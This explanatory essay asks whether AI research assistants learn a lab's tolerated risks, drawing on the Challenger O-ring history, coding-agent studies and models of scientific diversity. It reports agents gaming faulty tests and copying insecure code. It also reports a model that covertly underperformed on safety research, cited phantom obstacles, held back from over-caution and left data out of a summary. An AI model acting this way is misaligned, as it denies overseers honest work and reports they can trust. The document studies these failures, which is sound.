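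How much people write may matter less than what share of the documents they write. If staff and agents each write 1,000 documents a month, AI's share is 50%, and with *g* at 1.2 the mistaken assumption settles at 5% of documents. If agents then write 9,000 a month while staff still write 1,000, AI's share rises to 90%, and the assumption can keep spreading until it is in every document in the lab.

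## Can an assistant learn to treat a lab's tolerated risks as normal?

A mistaken assumption can spread through a lab's files because nobody notices it, but a lab can also notice a problem, study it and decide to live with it. If nothing bad happens, staff may accept a slightly worse version next time, and each decision will look routine in the files.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. The idea comes from Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how NASA came to accept the flaw that destroyed the shuttle.

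An AI assistant might pick up the same habit from a lab's files, though this is partly an inference. The best evidence comes from experiments in which coding agents copied flaws and cheats they found in existing work.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters out of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to reach the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

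When tests and flights showed otherwise, engineers at the two organisations repeatedly explained the unexpected results and judged the risk acceptable. Each judgement then became the baseline for the next flight.

| Date | What went wrong | Explanation | What the official record then showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–80 | In a test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol didn't expect this to cause significant problems | The joint had a working backup |
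| 1981 | Hot gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches | Holes in the protective putty let a jet of gas through | No entry in the problem-tracking system |
| 1982–83 | Tests showed that the second ring might not seal | Managers thought it would still work in most cases | The joint had no reliable backup, but a waiver let flights continue |
| 1984 | Erosion appeared in two joints on one flight | Erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory | "Not a constraint to future launches" |
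| 1985 | A ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup eroded too | An earlier leak check had missed the faulty seal | A formal constraint on launches, which the project manager waived for every flight |

The safety margin in 1984 was only about 5%, and the erosion in 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the pressure of the leak check, even though they knew higher pressure made more holes in the putty. After an earlier increase on another set of joints, damage there had risen from one in nine flights to over half.

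In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), which summarises the book's argument, Vaughan says the critical decision was the first one, when engineers expected no damage, found some and accepted it. Later warnings were hard to read because flights with damage alternated with flights without it, and engineers thought the cold weather before one badly damaged flight was unlikely to happen again. By mid-1985 every flight had erosion, which reassured staff because they had predicted it.

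Official paperwork gave each of these judgements authority. NASA required a waiver for any part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. It approved one for the joint less than a week before a launch in April 1983, but several documents still listed the joint as having a backup long afterwards. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis warned that cold made leaks more likely. The analysis had been cut to a one-page chart by the time it reached NASA's top-level review, and the chart called the risk acceptable and didn't mention temperature.

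Thiokol asked NASA to close the erosion problem in December 1985, while its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who wrote the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system marked the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, so the launch constraint didn't come up in the final reviews. Managers later said this entry was an error.

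The Commission thought NASA had accepted growing risks apparently because it had got away with them before. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan expected to find misconduct but concluded from the archives that managers had followed NASA's procedures. A 1981 NASA document set out an "Acceptable Risk Process". Some of the engineers who objected on the eve of the launch had previously recommended flying.

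If Vaughan is right, an assistant that carefully follows its lab's procedures wouldn't necessarily help, because the lab could have come to accept the risk by following those same procedures.

### How a lab's files could carry the same pattern

Suppose a lab's agents sometimes skip a permission check, and the lab investigates if the rate rises by more than a quarter from one model to the next. The rate starts at 2% of sessions and rises by a fifth with each new model. No single increase triggers an investigation, but after six increases the rate is about 6%, three times the starting rate. A fixed limit of 3% would have triggered an investigation after the third increase.

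Each time the lab accepts a higher rate, it might leave a trace in its files, such as a waiver, a higher alert threshold, a muted alert, or a "known issue" comment. Doubts about these decisions are easier to lose, because someone might raise them only in a meeting or in a memo that few people read. NASA engineers objected strongly to the joint's design in two memos, in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either.

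An assistant could therefore see the new threshold in hundreds of configuration files and the objection once, if at all. If it trains on those files, it will learn to write the new threshold. If it looks them up, it will find plenty of examples to copy.

Several safeguards could also weaken together, which Carlucci and colleagues call "correlated control drift". Their systems-safety paper describes a generic frontier lab where the same policies shape how developers use agents, what the agents may do, how reviewers check code and when monitors raise an alert. Over time, staff there grant more exceptions and remove alerts that have never caught a real problem. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code to review grows.

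Each change may be reasonable, but they all result from the same pressures and reduce the margin for error. A problem that gets past the monitor is then more likely to get past the reviewer too. Challenger's O-rings had a similar weakness, because the same joint movement that strained the first ring could also stop the second from sealing. As with codebase saturation, Carlucci and colleagues didn't observe this drift in a real lab.

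An assistant could speed up the drift toward treating tolerated risks as normal by copying each new project's configuration from the last one, or it could slow the drift by objecting to the exceptions it finds.

### Do agents copy flaws they can recognise?

The closest test of whether convention can override what a model knows comes from software security. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical programming tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

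In the more controlled of their two experiments, Sun and colleagues had agents build web applications from written specifications. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The project folder contained either no other applications or up to five finished ones, which were all secure or all insecure. The agents didn't need the finished applications for the task, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers then attacked the new applications to test whether they were secure.

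The three agents were GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with an empty project, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4. Both effects were small and similar in size.

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places that once had a known memory bug, removed the code there, and asked agents to write it again from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or left it out. The researchers added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the other three agents for this test.

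The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the biggest drop, from 91% to 42%. The tasks couldn't be done without the surrounding project, so there was no neutral version to compare with, and some of the gap may come from secure examples helping rather than insecure ones hurting.

Sun and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the prompt.

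| Added instruction | Effect on the C and C++ tasks |
|---|---|
| None | Insecure surroundings lowered security by 25 to 49 points, depending on the agent |
| Follow the project's structure and style | The gap widened to between 39 and 55 points |
| Be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code, or follow good security practice | The gap narrowed to between 11 and 32 points |

Even with the reminder about good practice, GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions were secure every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was insecure. In the web experiment, the warning about existing bugs also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code. The warning seems to have made agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell good examples from bad.

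Sun and colleagues took insecure solutions written by GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they were following similar code elsewhere in the project.

The agents rarely volunteered a warning. When their solutions were insecure, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in 11.8% of its final messages and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. The other three agents never mentioned it.

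Models don't always explain their own choices accurately, but the comparison between secure and insecure surroundings doesn't depend on the agents' explanations. The result also fits the earlier finding that models can act on a claim they would reject if asked directly. A research assistant could plausibly know that muting an alert is risky and still mute it in the next experiment, because that is how the lab sets up its experiments.

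Agents' work barely changed, though, when the insecure neighbours had kinds of flaws that didn't apply to the new application. The agents seem to have copied particular patterns without becoming careless in general. If safety research works the same way, a lab's tolerance for one risk wouldn't automatically make its assistant tolerate unrelated ones.

The agents only read the code, so the study doesn't show what training on that code would do. It also covers a single step and doesn't follow a flaw through many rounds of copying.

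### What changes once a team accepts a cheat

Unlike most vulnerable code, a waiver shows that somebody approved it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested the effect of approval on about 20,000 AI agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

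Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the teammate's code, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when all their teammates' work was honest. The system accepted anything that passed the visible tests, so nobody had decided that cheating was fine.

In one experiment, some agents cheated without seeing an example of cheating. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

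Vaid then kept the cheat the same but added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. This lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which may explain why so many copied it.

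Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had marked it as accepted. Vaughan made a somewhat similar point about NASA, where objections had to overcome a precedent after the first decision.

The wording of the record also matters. A note saying that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. So a "known issue" comment might help if it says what is wrong, but one that only tells people to ignore a failure gives an assistant much less information.

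It's less clear how far cheating carries over to other work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

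Models also differ a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it copied insecure code in Sun and colleagues' study. This may be because Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating, while Sun and colleagues' standard prompt didn't mention security. An assistant might follow its lab's written rules and still copy risky habits that no rule covers.

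Every task in Vaid's study was a programming problem with a faulty test, and the agents' weights never changed. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a model's training data would have a lasting effect.

### Could an assistant notice what staff have stopped noticing?

A lab's files also record incidents, corrections and objections. At Thiokol, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a July 1985 memo that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". An assistant that had read everything might have found that memo, the unanswered ones from the 1970s, and the 18 pages behind the one-page chart.

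It might also have found the pattern in the temperature data. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had O-ring damage and saw nothing unusual. By the Commission's count, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included the four coldest.

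This is easy to see in hindsight, when everyone knows which variable mattered. Still, an assistant could run a comparison like this for many variables in minutes, and wouldn't get tired of reading the same alert. It could also list every exception that staff had meant to be temporary.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that whether an assistant mentions a flaw depends heavily on what the lab asks it to do. Agents found the flaw most of the time when asked to review their code, but rarely mentioned it otherwise. An assistant that is only asked to set up the next experiment may never mention the exceptions it is copying.

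Someone also has to act on the warning. NASA had the full record of the Challenger disaster when the shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied Vaughan's term to NASA's decisions about foam loss. Vaughan remembers a woman at a NASA lunch saying in tears that she couldn't believe they had done this again.

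An experiment could show which effect is larger. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a lab's safety files as they are, train a second copy on the same files with the old exceptions corrected, and leave a third without this training. Each copy would then set up experiments where following the lab's practice would be risky. The researchers would count how often each copy repeated the exception, how often it raised the problem without being asked, and how often it found the problem when asked to look.

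If the first copy repeated exceptions more often than the untrained copy and flagged them less often, the files would mainly be teaching it to tolerate risks. If it flagged them more often, the incident reports and objections would be having the larger effect. The second copy would help separate the effect of the exceptions from that of everything else in the files.

A lab could also check its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of permission exceptions. If a lab logged whether a person or an agent added or removed each one, it could see whether agents were making the list longer or shorter. Nobody appears to have published either kind of test using a lab's safety documents.

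## How different are the labs' models, and would private data push them further apart?

An assistant that has learned to treat its own lab's exceptions as normal may not flag them, but another lab's assistant might. Using a second assistant only helps if the two make different mistakes. Studies of public models suggest that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, though the amount of overlap depends a lot on how researchers measure it. None of these studies compares assistants trained on private files, so any claim about how those files would change the overlap is mostly inference.

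### Counting shared mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Researchers therefore compare two models' agreement rate with the rate expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 90% of them right. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10, so their results would match on 820. Now suppose they actually share 55 of their 100 mistakes. They would both be right on 855 questions, and their results would match on 910. A measure called error consistency expresses the extra agreement as a share of the most there could be:

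*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that this measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Their measure, CAPA, keeps the formula but counts only identical answers as agreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to each answer. If one model gives answer A an 80% probability and answer B 20%, and another gives them 70% and 30%, the chance that both pick the same answer is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%.

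### Similar models or hard questions?

The calculation of *k* assumed that every question was equally difficult. Suppose instead that 800 of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and the other 200 are so hard that each model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Each model still scores 90% overall, but two unrelated models would now share 50 mistakes by chance instead of 10, and their results would match on 900 questions. The 55 shared mistakes are then only 5 more than expected by chance, and *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

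*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this kind of correction to real results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by the AI company Hugging Face. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability together. Much of the similarity that earlier studies had reported disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

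However, the difficulty estimates come from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will just look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated when analysed on their own but looked more alike as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

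The right baseline probably depends on what a lab wants to know. A lab choosing a second model to review its assistant's work needs to know whether the reviewer will miss the same mistakes. It matters little whether that happens because the models are alike or because the mistakes are hard to spot. But researchers studying whether private training data pushes models apart should try to control for how hard the mistakes are to spot.

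### Does it matter who built the model?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It also estimates how much more often this happens when the same company built both models, after adjusting for accuracy and other features.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing | Extra if one company built both |
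|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points |

Sharing a developer made a fairly small difference to how often two models chose the same wrong answer, compared with the gap of nearly 30 points between the rate for all pairs and the rate expected from random guessing. Accuracy mattered more. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13.5 points more often than two average models did.

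Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models are all old now, and the comparison didn't adjust for question difficulty the way Jo and colleagues did.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. The pairs still shared more mistakes than expected, with an average excess of about 0.14 on a scale like *k*'s. This correction apparently doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, so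 some of the excess may come from difficulty.

Tieman and Markou also found that some pairs of models were much more independent than others. They ran the models' answers to open-ended prompts through a file compression program, which can shrink two texts further if they share patterns. The pairs with the most shared patterns had an average excess of 0.167 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.086 for the pairs with the fewest. The excess had almost no relation to how similar the answers were in meaning.

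The developer's name can therefore be a poor guide to whether two models will make different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a large Qwen model, from Alibaba, were more like those of a judge from Google's Gemma family than those of a smaller Qwen model. Adding a second stage of checking helped most when its errors overlapped least with the original judge's. The gain was 10 points when error consistency, a measure of this overlap, was 0.34, and 3 points when it was 0.65, although the study compared only six setups.

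Using a different base model seems to make judges' errors a bit less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two judges trained the same way from the same base model, but with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

The overlap also affects oversight. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models, and every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Using a rival lab's model as a reviewer would avoid this problem only if that model makes different mistakes.

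Models are still far from identical. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model.

### Do they have the same research ideas?

A lot of research involves guessing what will work, so forecasting is a closer match to it than legal exam questions, which have known answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

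The paper compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. That comparison might exaggerate the difference, because forecasts have their own version of the difficulty problem. If something very unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction. For a fair comparison, people and models would need to answer the same questions.

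There is a similar dispute about open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 prompts with many possible good answers and used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

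Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are less impressive than they look. Jiang and colleagues' comparison was with responses to unrelated prompts, which had a typical similarity of about 11%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt had a typical similarity of 70% to 72% even when they gave different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still passed 80% two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remained.

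Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so it's hard to know whether the models are unusually repetitive. The researchers made a small attempt to collect human answers, but it failed because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

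*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) has the most relevant comparison. For each of 11,683 published papers, the researchers gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, then asked for a new idea. An AI model sorted the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap each was meant to fill, such as a missing explanation or a risk of failure.

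Only 12.1% of the human ideas were mainly about connecting separate lines of research, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The models were told to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which probably encouraged them to propose connections, so these figures may overstate how much they differ from human researchers. But all the models had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the differences between models.

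To match the human mix of ideas, 35% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas would have to move to another category, compared with 51% of GPT-5.4-mini's. So at least 16% of one model's ideas would have to move to match the other's. Size could explain part of this gap, since GPT-5.4-mini is a small model. But size can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-8B is also small and was closer to the human mix than any of the three OpenAI models.

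If researchers use these models heavily, their research could narrow too. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, cite an analysis of more than 41 million papers in which AI tools made individual scientists more productive but reduced the range of topics scientists explored.

### What pulls models together and what pushes them apart

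Several forces probably make labs' models more alike and others less, but hardly anyone has measured them separately.

| Force | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same web text and published papers | More alike | Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data as a cause, but couldn't test it |
| Training on text that rivals' models wrote | More alike | Also a suggestion by Jiang and colleagues |
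| Competing on the same benchmarks | More alike | Argument only |
| Researchers moving between labs | More alike | Argument only |
| Private code and documents | Less alike | Google's model learned Google's conventions, but nobody compared its errors with other labs' models |
| In-house training tasks | Less alike | Indirect, from one lab's successive models |
| Different alignment methods | Less alike | Experiments on small models, such as Li and colleagues' cheese example |

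Some labs try to prevent training on another lab's model output, which is one of the forces that make models more alike. Meta limits the use of Claude Code and Codex because it worries that their output could get into its training data. It wants to replace these expensive tools with its own, according to The Information. OpenAI has also strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, according to its GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

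These rules are about contracts and competition, but they might also keep the labs' models more different. Meta's worry also shows that private data doesn't always push models apart. If Claude wrote much of a rival's code, training on that code could make the rival's model more like Claude. Meta can control what its engineers do much more easily than it can filter all AI-written text from the public web.

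If private files do make models differ more, the studies of similarity might not detect it. In the earlier example, a lab's staff favoured a monitoring method, and an ideal predictor trained partly on their files recommended it 27% of the time after a neutral prompt and 79% of the time after one with an internal clue. A second lab might have the same amount of private text, but staff who recommend the method only 10% of the time.

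At the second lab, the figures would be 19% and 12%. The leaderboards and idea tests all use neutral prompts, so the two labs' models could look nearly the same on them and still give opposite advice when used inside the labs. Real models separate the two settings less neatly than this, and later training could weaken the effect, but a public test would probably still underestimate the difference between them.

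### A research bias that one model had and an earlier one didn't

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, describes a bias in how GPT-6 Astra does research. When staff used Astra for safety work, they had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. A project on AI sabotage was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

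OpenAI tested whether its models underperform on safety research by changing only the names, comments and documentation in coding tasks, so that the same work looked like either safety research or research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, according to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

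Ethical doubts seem to be involved in the gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, reports how large the gap was as OpenAI removed different kinds of attempts from the results.

| Attempts removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to hold back | 4.7 points |
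| Also those where its reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious about work such as training a model to evade monitors. It found no evidence that Astra had a strategy to obstruct safety research. But Astra could have refused openly, and in one case it instead left a grading model's reasoning out of a data export and decided not to mention this in its summary.

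The bias also appeared in employees' everyday coding sessions, where Astra's reasoning showed a decision to hold back without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably undercounts, since most of the gap in the experiment remained after OpenAI removed the attempts where the reasoning showed such a decision.

The cause of the bias is still unknown, and OpenAI didn't trace it to private documents. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, where one of the graders sometimes scored quiet withholding above both open refusal and full effort. OpenAI also suspected a fine-tuning dataset. Subtracting that dataset's effect from the model's weights closed the gap, but other experiments didn't show that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour.

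This is still some of the best evidence that a lab's own training choices can change how a model does safety research. Two OpenAI models that presumably shared much of their training data behaved differently on the same tasks. Nobody intended the difference, and a general coding benchmark wouldn't have shown it.

There is much less evidence on whether other labs' models have the same bias. Thezvi quotes an employee of MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, who says Astra makes subtle mistakes in MIRI-related work while Claude is eager to help. This is the impression of one person, who admits to negative feelings about OpenAI.

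### Too similar or too different?

For tasks with a known answer, too much similarity between models looks like the bigger risk today. The same is probably true when models judge each other's work or suggest a first batch of research ideas. The baseline problem makes it uncertain exactly how similar the models are, but a lab shouldn't assume that another company's model will catch its assistant's mistakes.

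The models differ more noticeably in how they behave during safety research. Astra's bias was harmful, but a model without it allowed the sabotage project to continue and gave OpenAI something to compare Astra with. If every available model had shown the same reluctance, researchers might have concluded that the tasks were just hard. Anthropic had a similar reason to compare notes with OpenAI in a joint evaluation, since no single team can think of every useful test.

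Nobody has measured how similar the labs' assistants are on alignment questions that require judgment, such as whether an honesty test is any good. They probably share the assumptions in published papers, and each could pick up others from its own lab's files. In the earlier example, the claim that the honesty test was validated came from one lab's design document, so another lab's assistant would have a decent chance of questioning it. If a well-known public benchmark also scored vague answers as honest, assistants at every lab might accept the mistake.

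## Do different priors across labs help or hurt the search for alignment methods?

If training on private files gives labs' assistants different priors, one lab's assistant may flag an assumption that another's would not. The labs will also try different methods, miss different flaws and find it harder to compare results. Whether this helps the field depends a lot on whether the labs share their findings.

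Nobody seems to have tested with real labs whether different priors help or hurt the search for alignment methods. The case for diversity comes mainly from mathematical models of scientific communities, and critics have found serious problems with some of them. Anthropic's experiments with teams of AI agents are more direct evidence, although all the agents on a team were copies of one model.

### Why a field might want its researchers to disagree

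In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asks what would happen if every scientist followed the evidence perfectly. In the 1780s, chemists had to choose between the old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released, and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 51% to 49% one morning, and that an experiment at noon reverses the figures. Perfectly rational chemists would all work on phlogiston until they heard the result, then all switch to the new chemistry. At any given time, nobody would be working on the other theory, even though it had a 49% chance of being right.

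Kitcher then models a choice between two methods of working out a molecule's structure. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds when *n* people work on it is:

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people add the most. If at most one of the methods can work, the best number of people to put on the more promising method, out of *N* in total, is:

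*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 20 researchers, *k* is 0.1, and *p* is 50% for the first method and 30% for the second. The formula gives about 12.6 researchers for the first method. Putting 13 people on the first method and seven on the second gives a 51% chance of success, compared with 43% if all 20 work on the first. But if there are only five researchers, all of them should work on the first method.

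If every lab's assistant gives the first method a 50% chance of success and the second 30%, they may all recommend the first. But if one lab's files have made its assistant too optimistic about the second, the field splits its work between the two without anyone planning it. Kitcher's example of useful stubbornness is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out.

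However, labs with identical priors might also split the work, because they compete. Kitcher considers scientists who all want the same prize, which goes at random to one of the people using the successful method. In the example above, if all 20 people used the first method, each would have a 2.2% chance of the prize, and the first person to switch to the second would have a 2.9% chance. People would keep switching until 16 were on the first method and four on the second. That split gives the group a 50% chance of success, so competition alone would achieve most of the possible gain.

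This works less well when a method needs many people before it makes progress, since one person who switched to it would achieve almost nothing. Kitcher thinks separate laboratories can help, because a director can move a whole group at once. A frontier lab can presumably move a group of agents even more easily.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is right. That's reasonable when the question is about a molecule, but much less so when it's about a poorly defined part of alignment. If one lab develops an unusual measure of honesty, the other labs may have no agreed way to check whether it's better than theirs.

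### How sharing results can end a search too early

Different priors help only while researchers keep acting on them. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how sharing results can make a group give up on a good idea too soon.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one they already understand well. Their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. The other two learn nothing about it from their own work.

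The new treatment is better, but each test has a 40% chance of giving a discouraging result. Such a result would be 60% likely if the treatment were worse, so it multiplies each researcher's odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If both tests are discouraging and everyone sees both, the odds fall to four ninths of what they were. The most optimistic researcher's confidence that the treatment is better drops from 66% to 46%, and the others end up lower.

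Nobody then tests the new treatment again. This has a 16% chance of happening in the first round, even though all four researchers have reasoned correctly. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have been about 56% confident in the new treatment and would have run another test.

Zollman's full model, which two economists first developed, repeats this process with larger groups:

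1. Each researcher starts with a random level of confidence that the new method is better.
2. Each one uses the method they currently prefer and gets a result that depends partly on luck.
3. Each one sees their own result and the results of the people they are in contact with, then updates by Bayes' rule.
4. The group repeats steps 2 and 3 until everyone has gone back to the old method, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

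Zollman ran this simulation 10,000 times for each group. In some groups everyone saw everyone's results, and in others each person saw only the results of two neighbours. The groups with fewer contacts were more likely to settle on the better method but took longer to do it. When only one person in a group of six was still testing the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round if the group was highly connected.

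This seems to be an argument for labs to keep secrets, but Zollman later found that researchers who start with stronger beliefs also keep exploring for longer, according to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017). If the most optimistic researcher had started at 80% instead of 66%, two discouraging results would have left them at 64%, and they would have kept testing. So labs whose assistants have different priors might be able to share every result and still keep testing several methods for a while.

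Rosenstock and colleagues also tested how often limiting contact between researchers helps. In Zollman's original simulations, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, so they were very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers, raising the new method's success rate to 51% cut the advantage of having fewer contacts to under two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage disappeared.

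Limiting contact also helped less when there were more researchers. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, groups with few contacts found the better method every time, and fully connected groups found it 99.12% of the time. But the fully connected groups took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the others.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the methods are almost equally good. They also examined a 2016 model in which researchers sometimes deliberately try the method they think is worse. Groups with fewer contacts did better when the researchers did this 5% of the time, but fully connected groups did better when they did it 35% of the time.

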